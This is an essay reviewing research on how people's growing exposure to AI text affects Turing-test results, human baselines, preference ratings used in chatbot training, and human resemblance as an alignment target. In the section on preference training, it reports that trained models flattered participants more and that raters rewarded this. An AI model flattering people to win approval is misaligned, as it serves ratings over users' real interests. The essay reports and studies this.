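In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the prompt told GPT-4.5 to play a young, introverted person who uses slang, interrogators chose it over the real person in 73 percent of games. With only minimal instructions, it won 36 percent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 percent. ELIZA's low score suggests that interrogators weren't merely guessing, since guessing would have given each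 machine about half of its games.

Each time a machine wins this test, a real person is taken for AI. That happened in 479 of the 1,023 games, or 47 percent. The rate depends heavily on the opponent. People lost 73 percent of their games against GPT-4.5 with the slang prompt but only 23 percent against ELIZA. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often people seem like AI in general.

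Tests with a single chat partner give a clearer rate. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators judged real people to be human only 66 percent of the time, so they took about a third of them for AI. It also cites a study by Jannai and colleagues in which 1.5 million players identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of games overall and 60 percent of games against a bot. The players must have been right in more than 68 percent of games with a human partner, so they took fewer than 32 percent of people for bots. These tests all date from early 2025 or before, and the rates may have changed since.

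A small example shows how a model's pass rate can rise because people changed. Suppose interrogators rely on one clue, a stiffly polished phrase, which they treat as a sign of AI. If only one partner uses such a phrase, they choose the other as human, and otherwise they guess. If people use one in a share *h* of chats and the model in a share *m*, then

model's win rate = 1/2 + (*h* − *m*)/2

If *h* is 10 percent and *m* is 40 percent, the model wins 35 percent of games. If people pick up the phrases and *h* rises to 30 percent, the same model wins 45 percent. In a test of 100 games, 35 wins is clearly fewer than guessing would produce, but 45 could easily come from guessing, so researchers would conclude that interrogators can no longer tell the model from a person. If people instead avoid phrases that sound like AI, *h* falls and the model does worse.

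When each judge talks to a single partner, the standard for the model is how often people pass as human, and that rate can change if people write differently. In the earlier test, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, well short of the 66 percent for people. If people came to sound so much like AI that their own rate fell to 50 percent, GPT-4 would match them without having improved.

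Interrogators use many clues besides writing style. In Jones and Bergen's test, they cited linguistic style more often than any other kind of reason, but in only 27 percent of their verdicts. Other reasons included how the conversation flowed and whether a partner avoided questions. Uptake of AI style would therefore probably change a pass rate by less than the one-clue example suggests. It could still put people at a disadvantage against a model prompted to use slang, because the model may sound less like AI than they do.

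Interrogators' judgments can also change as they learn new signs of AI or get used to old ones. Jones and Bergen published their transcripts, so researchers could ask today's readers to judge the 2025 chats with people alongside new chats with people on similar topics. If readers mistook the new chats for AI more often, the way people chat would probably have changed. Readers of a transcript can't ask their own questions, so their error rates wouldn't match those of a live test, but the comparison between old and new chats would still be fair.

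A Turing test's rules also affect its results. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, which suggests that short tests make it easier for a model to pass as human. Differences in models and prompts may also explain part of why these results differ from Jones and Bergen's.

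Wellyanto and colleagues used a stricter standard, asking whether a machine can pass for one particular person among people who know them. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's messages. Interrogators correctly chose the researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and chose the system over friends imitating the researcher in 7 of 10. Both results are compatible with guessing, so the test was too small to show that the system is indistinguishable from the researcher or better than the friends. The design lets interrogators compare the system with a specific person rather than a general idea of how people write. But if that person's style has changed over the ten years, a system that copies the old messages may seem less like them than it should.

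Some benchmarks measure human-likeness without a judge, by comparing a model's text with a human reference. ROUGE, a common family of metrics for summaries, measures how much of the reference also appears in the model's text. Suppose the model writes "The study highlights crucial benefits" and a person wrote "The study shows important benefits" in 2021. Three of the person's five words match, so the score is 60 percent. If a person in 2026 writes "The study highlights important benefits", four words match and the score is 80 percent, even though the model's sentence hasn't changed.

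A model that writes as people do today loses points when it is scored against old human references. Researchers can score the same model text against both old and new references for the same task. If the score is higher against the new references, the difference comes from the references. When developers train a model to write like people, a higher score could likewise come from a change in the model or in the references.

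### How much test conditions change the baseline

Even when participants don't use AI, the way researchers test them can determine whether people or models score higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 questions about images under four sets of conditions. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Their accuracy was 66.9 percent when they saw the image briefly and the question only afterwards, and 81.0 percent when they knew the question beforehand and had unlimited time. Of 20 models, 13 beat people in the first case and six in the second.

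This 14-point difference is more than twice the six-point error in the earlier example, where a model had written 30 percent of the answers. Baselines from different years are therefore hard to compare unless the conditions match, because an apparent change in people may come entirely from a different time limit.

Published baselines can be hard to reproduce for the same reason. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95 percent, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached at most 60.6 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The comparison is approximate because the researchers used only a sample of the questions and simplified the answer options. Participants also viewed the images at a fixed size, which may have made some details impossible to see. A baseline collected this way partly reflects the limits of the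 display, and Kang and colleagues recommend either letting people zoom in or labelling the score as display-limited.

Most reports leave out the information needed to spot such problems. Kang and colleagues checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one paper stated a time limit. Reporting is poor more generally. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compared the public documentation of 635 benchmarks with a list of recommended items and found that the median benchmark's documentation included only 10.7 percent of them.

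### What to report about a human baseline

A good starting point is STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. In McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the requirements for a human baseline cover three areas:

- **Participants:** how many took part, what qualified them and how the researchers recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample.
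- **Scores:** the human results with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the model's test.
- **Conditions:** the time allowed and actually spent, the resources available, the incentives to do well, and any problems such as poor motivation.

If a report has no human baseline, STREAM requires it to explain why and give another way to interpret the model's score, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found noticeable differences.

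McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which advises calculating the necessary number of participants in advance and warns that researchers sometimes shorten the human test to save money, making the scores less comparable. McCaslin and colleagues show why the number of participants matters with an invented example, in which 15 experts average 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 51.7 to 72.3. A six-point error from AI-written answers would fall within that range. A small study therefore has little chance of detecting the effect of AI use in the scores, so it needs to prevent that use.

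McCaslin and colleagues also value human performance as a more static comparison than the scores of the latest models. That is reasonable, but people's habits and tools now change too, so a report needs some further details:

- **Which people "human" stands for:** unaided people, people as they now work, or people before AI. A headline that says only "human level" should name the group as well.
- **The date:** when people produced the answers, which may be years before the benchmark's publication. For stored work, the report should give a date for each item where possible.
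- **AI access:** whether the rules allowed AI, which tools and versions people could use, and how the researchers enforced the rules. A report that says only "internet access" leaves this unclear.
- **Usual AI use:** how often participants use AI for this kind of task. Without this, a reader can't tell whether people who worked without AI were doing something normal or unfamiliar.
- **Refusals and dropouts:** how many people declined or left because of the rules on AI, and what the researchers paid.
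- **Suspected AI answers:** how many there were, and the human average with and without them.

For a benchmark that will be used for years, researchers should also keep some tasks private and give them to a new group of people every year or two under the same conditions. If the new group scores higher, researchers can report the model's lead over both groups. A shrinking lead over new participants, with a steady lead over the original ones, would show that human performance had changed while the model's had not.

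## Collecting preference ratings from people exposed to AI text

Many people who rate chatbots' answers now read AI text every day. If that has changed what they like, it will also change the models trained on their ratings, and even a slight change in taste can have a large effect.

### From choices to rewards

A reward model gives every answer a number, called its reward. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which can also rank players from the results of their games. If answer A has reward *a* and answer B has reward *b*, the probability that a rater chooses A is

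P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula also works backwards:

*a* − *b* = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters choose one wording over another 52.4 percent of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10.

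Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a common method that does this directly from the choices, without a separate reward model. Lowering a setting called β lets the model move further. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds that the model writes A rather than B by e^((*a* − *b*)/β). The table shows the effect on a model that used the slightly favoured wording in 20 percent of its answers before training.

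| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with the favoured wording after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 63% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 97% |

Although the raters were almost evenly split, training rewards the model slightly more each time it uses the favoured wording, so it can end up using that wording almost always instead of reproducing the split. Real training often stops before the optimum, and other qualities of an answer also affect its reward, so these figures only illustrate how the effect works.

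Kirk and colleagues observed this kind of amplification. They trained a small Llama model on ratings that people from many countries had given in 2023, and 530 of those people returned in 2025 to try it. The trained model's first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original. Each additional 100 characters multiplied by 1.57 the odds that participants would choose an answer. The trained models also flattered people more and acted more like a friend, and participants tended to rate answers with these traits higher.

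### A slight preference for certain words

Juzek and Ward tested whether raters' preferences could explain AI vocabulary. They had two versions of Llama, one with preference training and one without, continue almost 10,000 research abstracts from 2020. The trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often. They scored each word by how much more often the trained version used it. They then had the trained version write many abstracts from the same notes, and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had far more high-scoring words than the other. They left out notorious words such as "delve" and "realm".

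AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, 90 percent of them in Africa. They excluded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the high-scoring words 52.4 percent of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 55 percent. A slight preference is therefore likely but not established.

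When the abstract with more high-scoring words included "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. That corresponds to a reward penalty of 0.14 instead of a bonus of 0.18. Participants may have recognised "nuanced" as an AI word and disliked it, much as podcast speakers seem to have begun avoiding "delve". But Juzek and Ward noticed the difference only after collecting the data, and the averages imply that only about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. If people do react against recognisable AI words, training on new ratings would lead a model to drop its best-known words and keep the less conspicuous ones.

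The experiment also took place about two years after ChatGPT's release. Participants might have learned to like these words from chatbots, in which case their preference would be a result of AI style rather than its cause. Preference data from before November 2022 would be a better test. Juzek and Ward suggest other explanations. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, and young raters may favour words that were already spreading.

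Other evidence suggests that preference training affects models' writing style, but not always in the same direction. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that further training moves models away from human style and makes detectors flag their text more often. But Freeburg found that a Llama model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before further training and none afterwards, while GPT-4.1 used 10.62.

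*Not X, but When* (2026) found that commercial models used a Mandarin sentence pattern 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human text. Ten of 12 openly available models used it less than 0.5 times, although all the model families had gone through further training and two of them had gone through preference training. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes a similar habit in AI text to human feedback, but acknowledges that this is inferred from studies of single words. Developers' private rating data could settle whether human feedback is the cause, but developers rarely publish it.

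### Ratings supplied by a model

Today's ratings could differ from those of 2022 because a model supplied some of them, or because exposure to AI text made its style seem normal or good to raters, or tiresome. A developer needs to know which of these happened, since ratings from a model don't reflect human taste.

Research summarised in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that models used as judges favour text they can easily predict, and prefer typical AI style in creative writing. Even a small share of ratings from such models could produce a result like Juzek and Ward's. If people had no preference, and 8 percent of ratings came from a model that chose the AI-style text 80 percent of the time, 52.4 percent of all ratings would favour that text. At the 1 percent rate of AI assistance that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, where Juzek and Ward also recruited, the figure would be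 only 50.3 percent.

Ratings from a model can be hard to detect from averages. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the role of each participant and rank four chatbots after reading that person's conversations with them. Its overall scores for the four chatbots almost matched the human scores, but it picked the individual's favourite only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time.

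### Whether exposure makes AI prose more appealing

People often come to like things simply because they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. This effect could raise ratings of AI prose, but comparisons of heavy and light AI users show little sign of it. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), frequent users rated the logic of AI writing at 3.69 and occasional users at 3.49, but the two groups rated its style almost the same (2.89 and 2.86). *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that people who use AI writing tools every day were more comfortable reading text while an AI was generating it, but frequency of use explained less than 1 percent of the variation. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because people who like AI prose may use AI more.

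Following the same people over time avoids that problem. Among Kirk and colleagues' 530 returning participants, the share using AI daily rose from 5.3 percent in 2023 to 32.3 percent in 2025. Even so, 92 percent agreed that their 2023 description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

This doesn't show that their taste in prose stayed the same, because people's stated preferences can leave out much of what they rate highly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the original 2023 ratings. Answer length, which wasn't in the survey of people's priorities, was the strongest predictor of ratings. Lists and headings also raised ratings. Someone could therefore keep asking for "clear and factual" answers while coming to expect a different style.

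Using AI can change whether people prefer to talk to an AI or a human. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants talked to an AI every day for four weeks. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a human rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent. Among those assigned to other topics, it hardly changed. This doesn't show that exposure changes preferences for AI text, because people could come to trust a chatbot without liking its writing any better.

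### Differences between expert and general readers

Many people already prefer AI prose, whatever the reason. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote an opinion paragraph, then edited an AI version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), three chatbots and people with graduate training in creative writing wrote short passages in the style of famous authors. Then 28 trained writers and 516 other college-educated readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Going by the published odds ratios, the trained writers judged the AI passage better written in about 27 percent of comparisons, and the general readers in about 57 percent.

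The more confidently a detector labelled a passage as AI, the less the trained writers liked it, but general readers showed no such aversion. In *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2026), Dhillon says the trained writers disliked over-explained emotions and stock metaphors, while general readers cared more about clarity and flow. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on each author's books, the detector flagged 3 percent of the AI passages, down from 97 percent, and the trained writers chose the AI passage for quality 58 percent of the time.

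The experiment shows that preference ratings depend heavily on who the raters are. If a quarter of the raters had been trained writers and the rest general readers, preferences on the first set of passages would have split almost exactly evenly between AI and human prose. A reward model trained on those ratings would score the two about equally, even though each group preferred one over the other. Because the groups differed in their training as writers, the experiment doesn't show how reading more AI text affects taste.

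### Whether people tire of AI style

The best evidence that an AI's manner becomes tiresome is a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. About 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act either warm and eager for a relationship or cold and formal. People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session this advantage had shrunk to 4 points.

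Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so each accounted for about half of this change. Exposure can therefore make one manner less appealing and another more appealing. Ratings of how helpful the chatbots were did not converge in this way. The trial tested warmth, so it isn't direct evidence about headings or words like "crucial". But it shows that ratings from a first session, which developers often use for training, can overstate how much people will like a manner after a month.

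*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the largest study of changing judgements. It uses 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can also vote that both are bad. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024 and cover pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1 percent. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent.

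The increase also appeared when the researchers compared the same voters with themselves over time, so a change in who voted cannot fully explain it. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions made little difference. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but in 2024 those who did choose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

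People may have come to expect better answers as models improved, or they may have grown tired of AI style. The votes don't distinguish these explanations, and the site didn't record how much AI text each voter had read. The stable choices don't rule out fatigue with AI style, because both answers came from models and often shared that style. A penalty that applies equally to both answers cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward model trained only on choices between AI answers would never learn that people disliked a style common to all of them.

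### Separating changes in taste from inconsistency

People also contradict themselves for no lasting reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated the same comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. When their original preference was slight, this fell to 58.6 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Consistency may be higher when the stakes are clear. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), about 400 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney and changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 percent of the time.

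Random inconsistency weakens a preference in the data but doesn't reverse it. If raters truly prefer an answer 60 percent of the time but record the wrong choice one time in ten, the data will show 58 percent.

But inconsistency isn't always random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that less consistent raters judged potentially harmful requests about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. If a company hired a larger share of inconsistent raters one year, its data could show greater tolerance of harm even if nobody's values had changed. They also point out that most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed to check for such problems. In one dataset that did have repeats, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

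Nobody seems to have shown that exposure to AI changes how much people like its prose style. The evidence so far covers warmth, conversation partners and general satisfaction. Testing for a change would require randomly assigning people to read different amounts of AI text for several months and having them judge the same passages before and after. Without such a study, developers don't know whether raters' taste in prose has changed.

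### Checks for each round of ratings

The most useful check is to include the same comparison pairs in every round of ratings, without telling the raters. The answers in these pairs never change, so a change in raters' choices must come from the raters or the way they work. Some pairs should have the same content in a plain style and an AI-like style. Others should have an obvious difference in quality, such as a correct and an incorrect answer, to show whether raters are still paying attention.

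Keswani and colleagues repeated some questions both within a session and across sessions, and shuffled the order so that participants would not remember them. Developers can do the same. If raters change 15 percent of their choices within a day and 25 percent after a year, only the extra 10 points suggest a lasting change. Even when individual choices change, the average may not, since people can change in opposite directions.

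Detecting a fall from 58 to 48 percent on the fixed set takes about 390 independent ratings per round. Detecting a fall from 52.4 to 50 percent takes about 6,800, so a preference as slight as the one in Juzek and Ward's experiment could disappear without most developers noticing.

Raters should say which answer is better and whether each is good enough, because choices alone can't reveal a change that affects both answers. Chen and colleagues used unchanged models to correct such judgements on Chatbot Arena. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs without that model and subtracted it from the model's results. This correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They note that fixed questions and answers would be a stricter standard than unchanged models, which still receive new questions.

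Comparing AI answers with human answers of known date can show whether raters' taste for AI style as a whole is changing. A forum reply saved in 2021 can be reused for years if its advice stays current, so the nurse's question about night shifts would work better than one about software. Raters shouldn't know which answers people wrote. If they increasingly choose the old human answer over the same AI answer, they may be tiring of AI style. New human answers from supervised writers should go in a separate set, since those writers may have adopted some of that style.

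A preference dataset needs the same records as a collection of human texts, including the instructions and the raters' AI use, plus the model versions that generated the answers. Each rating needs its own date, because a dataset published in 2026 may combine ratings from several years.

These records let developers report results separately for different groups. For example, heavy AI users might choose the AI-style answer 50 percent of the time and everyone else 60 percent. If the share of heavy users among the raters rises from 30 to 70 percent, the overall figure falls from 57 to 53 percent even though no one's preferences have changed. Developers should also separate results for new and returning raters, experts and non-experts, and first- and second-language readers.

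### When present taste is the right target

A developer could object that a product should suit people's current tastes, not their tastes in 2021. This is a good argument for things like the length and tone of a chatbot's answers, if the raters resemble the users and have used the product long enough for its novelty to wear off. For example, if people now find the word "nuanced" irritating, there is no reason for a chatbot to keep using it. Chen and colleagues accept that some drift reflects users' real needs, and recommend reporting satisfaction by both a fixed and a current standard.

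The argument is weaker when the raters are not the users, because text that matches the raters' current taste can still annoy the users. Juzek and Ward note that many raters work in the Global South, while most complaints about words like "delve" come from the Global North.

Raters' current preferences are also a poor guide to qualities they can't judge. A forum reader may like the nurse's polished answer without knowing whether its advice on sleep is sound, so developers need experts to check the facts. Even when people judge their own experience, they may reward something that doesn't serve them well. Kirk and colleagues warn that the flattery their participants rewarded in short conversations could be harmful in the long term.

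Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier or later preference when the two conflict. Their answer depends on why the preference changed. A new view reached by thinking the question through deserves more weight than one that came from tiredness. Taste in prose is rarely as serious, but the reason for a change still matters, because models may have helped form the taste that developers then train them to satisfy.

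## Using resemblance to human behaviour as an alignment target

Preference ratings measure which answers people like. Some developers and researchers instead want a model to answer, judge or behave as people do. They treat a smaller difference between the model's behaviour and people's as a sign that the model is better aligned, meaning that it acts in line with human intentions or values. But the difference also shrinks if people start to behave more like the model.

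### What developers copy from people

One way to use resemblance as a target is to train a model to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of people doing a task well. Lambert describes this as the first step in turning a language model into an assistant. The argument for it is that competent people rarely do anything disastrous, so a model that imitates them should learn their restraint as well as their skill. But Yuan and colleagues point out that developers often train on answers generated by other models, so a model may imitate people only indirectly. They also show that training on preferences can make a model behave less like people, even when people wrote every answer and made every preference judgement.

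For questions with no right answer, a developer can try to match the spread of human opinion. If 60 percent of a population support a policy, the model should support it in 60 percent of its answers. Researchers call this distributional pluralism. The developer uses surveys of people as the target, and matching them seems desirable because it keeps the model from giving everyone the views of one group. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites audits in which commercial models' values resembled those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and evidence that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism.

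A model can also predict people's judgements without copying their habits. The developer collects people's verdicts, such as which of two actions is worse, in the hope that a system that can tell what people would condemn can avoid doing it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a stricter version that Keswani and colleagues proposed, in which the model must also weigh the considerations as the person does. Otherwise it might reach the right verdict for a reason that fails in another case.

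Finally, some researchers want models to stand in for survey respondents or experiment participants. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) lists tests of historical counterfactuals and hypothetical futures among the possible uses. A simulation aims to resemble people, including their faults, so resemblance isn't a sign of good values. A simulated voter, for example, should be as prejudiced as a real one. Resemblance still matters for safety if developers train other models on simulated people's reactions, an approach that the paper's summary of earlier research describes as promising.

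Alignment training can make a model worse at predicting human behaviour. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, one with alignment training and one without, on how well they predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and persuasion. In games with several rounds, the models without alignment training were better at predicting people's choices by nearly ten to one. The aligned models did better in one-shot textbook games and in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment training moves a model toward what people ought to do, which predicts what they actually do well until they start to retaliate and return favours.

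The arguments for imitation, matching opinion and predicting judgement all rely on human behaviour as independent evidence. A careful person's answer is worth copying because the care came from that person's own experience. If the person learned to answer that way from a chatbot, their agreement with the chatbot shows much less.

### Why a gap can close without the model improving much

Suppose researchers ask a chatbot contested questions and count how often it hedges by committing to neither side. It hedges 60 percent of the time, while people who answered the same questions in 2021 hedged 20 percent of the time. In 2026 the researchers repeat the comparison with a new chatbot and new participants. The chatbot now hedges 50 percent of the time and the people 35 percent. The gap has fallen from 40 percentage points to 15, which looks like great progress toward human behaviour.

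But the model moved only 10 points, while people moved 15. Comparing each chatbot with each group of people makes the split visible:

| | People in 2021 (20%) | People in 2026 (35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot (60%) | 40 points | 25 points |
| New chatbot (50%) | 30 points | 15 points |

The gap would have fallen to 25 points even if the developer had never changed the chatbot. Measured against the fixed 2021 reference, the new chatbot's gap is 30 points, which is three quarters of the original gap.

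The split is exact here because the gap is a simple difference. With other measures, it can depend on which change one counts first. With a Kullback–Leibler divergence like the one Yuan and colleagues use, people's shift accounts for 72 percent of the improvement if counted before the model's and 51 percent if counted after. Researchers who use such a measure should publish all four comparisons instead of a single split.

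None of this explains why people hedged more. If undisclosed use of the new chatbot were the only cause, the chatbot must have written half of the 2026 answers (half of 20 plus half of 50 is 35), which is implausible for a well-run study. At a 1 percent rate of AI assistance, like the one on Prolific, the human figure would rise by only 0.3 points. People may have picked up hedging from chatbots, or the questions may have become harder to answer for reasons unrelated to AI.

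People can also hide a model's progress by writing less like it. If they began to avoid hedging because it sounds like AI, and hedged only 10 percent of the time, the gap between them and the new chatbot would still be 40 points, even though the chatbot had changed by 10 points.

### When a model changes the people it is compared with

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change the data they are judged on. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic service reports that a road is quiet and drivers then crowd onto it, an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*. Großmann applies the idea to alignment,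 where an AI system can influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it, and calls this performative target shift.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would produce the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error after people reacted to that other model.

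Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance. A forecast of 62.5 percent is stable because it makes the true chance 62.5 percent. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is about 66.7 percent. The true chance is then 63.3 percent, so the forecast is slightly too high, but the coin is more biased and therefore easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

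Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error learning and steering. Learning fits the model to the existing data, while steering changes the data so that they are easier to fit. When the target is resemblance to human behaviour, steering makes people more like the model. This raises the score just as making the model more like people would, so a developer can benefit from steering without intending it.

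Stability doesn't show that a model is good either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never count against it even if a better model exists. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding a stable model select the one with the highest possible error after people react. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that predictions that influence people can always be made accurate but are often undesirable. A model could therefore agree closely with people today because it describes them well or because it has helped make them easy to describe.

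This goes beyond Goodhart's law, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. A model can exploit a flawed measure of resemblance without changing how anyone behaves, but even a perfect measure would record a smaller gap if people had become more like the model.

### How far a feedback loop could move people

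A simple calculation shows how such a loop might work. Suppose that people start with an old habit, such as hedging 20 percent of the time. In each round, developers retrain the model on current human answers, but preference training leaves it *c* points above them. People then settle between their old habit and the model's, giving the model a weight of *a*:

people's new level = (1 − *a*) × old habit + *a* × model's level

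With *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 10, the levels develop as follows:

| Round | Model | People afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 22% |
| 2 | 32% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 32.4% | 22.48% |
| Eventually | 32.5% | 22.5% |

Let *x* be the distance that people have moved from their old habit. The model is then *x* + *c* above that habit, and people stop moving when *x* = *a*(*x* + *c*). Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *ac*/(1 − *a*)

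which is 2.5 points here. If the developer had released the first model and never retrained it, people would have moved only 2 points, so the loop itself adds half a point.

A developer who tests each new model against current people would find a gap of 10 points every time and conclude that nothing had changed. But the gap between the model and people's old habit grows from 10 points to 12.5. The size of the effect depends heavily on *a*, the weight people give the model, which nobody has measured for hedging. People settle 10 points above their old habit at *a* = 0.5 and 40 points above it at *a* = 0.8.

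The loop settles because people keep moving back toward their old habit. If they instead start each round from their most recent habit, they move *ac*, or 2 points, every round and never settle. This could happen if children learn to write mostly from recent text and never acquire the old habit.

The two versions also differ in what happens if the developer removes the model's excess hedging, so that *c* is zero. In the first, people gradually return to 20 percent. In the second, they keep hedging at their current rate, and the model matches them perfectly. Every level of hedging is then stable, so current data can't show whether 20 or 40 percent was better.

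Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse a similar loop for beliefs. People tell a model what they think, the model combines their views, and they treat its answer as independent evidence even though it partly repeats their own opinions. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group becomes locked into a false belief if

number of people × model's trust in each person × each person's trust in the model > 1

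Trust of 1 means taking the other's view at face value. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. The paper cautions that trust tends to fall as groups grow, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold. The proof leaves out fact-checking and knowledge that models gain from sources other than people, both of which could prevent lock-in.

They also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run by a small OpenAI model. The agents repeatedly consulted an authority that could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion, although some agents moved to more hedged statements along the way. Because the agents were language models, the simulation is better evidence that the mechanism can work than that people behave this way.

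### Whether people's views change along with their words

A person can start writing "crucial" instead of "important" without changing their opinions. One person might call a new tax crucial while an opponent calls its repeal crucial. The best causal evidence that people pick up chatbots' vocabulary, from podcasts and the picture-description game, concerns words of this kind, so it doesn't show that chatbots have changed what people value.

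Hedging is harder to classify. Someone who writes "There are good arguments on both sides" may have real doubts, or may have a firm opinion and just be polite. Researchers could find out which by asking people for a choice or a probability as well as an essay. If the essays become more hedged but the choices or probabilities stay the same, only the style has changed.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (March 2026) includes an experiment on the conclusions people reach in essays. The researchers asked 100 people on Prolific to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot to use as they liked. They classed 27 of the 55 as heavy users, who had the chatbot generate a large part of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher in relative terms among heavy users than in the group without AI. For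 example, a share of 30 percent without AI would correspond to about 51 percent among heavy users.

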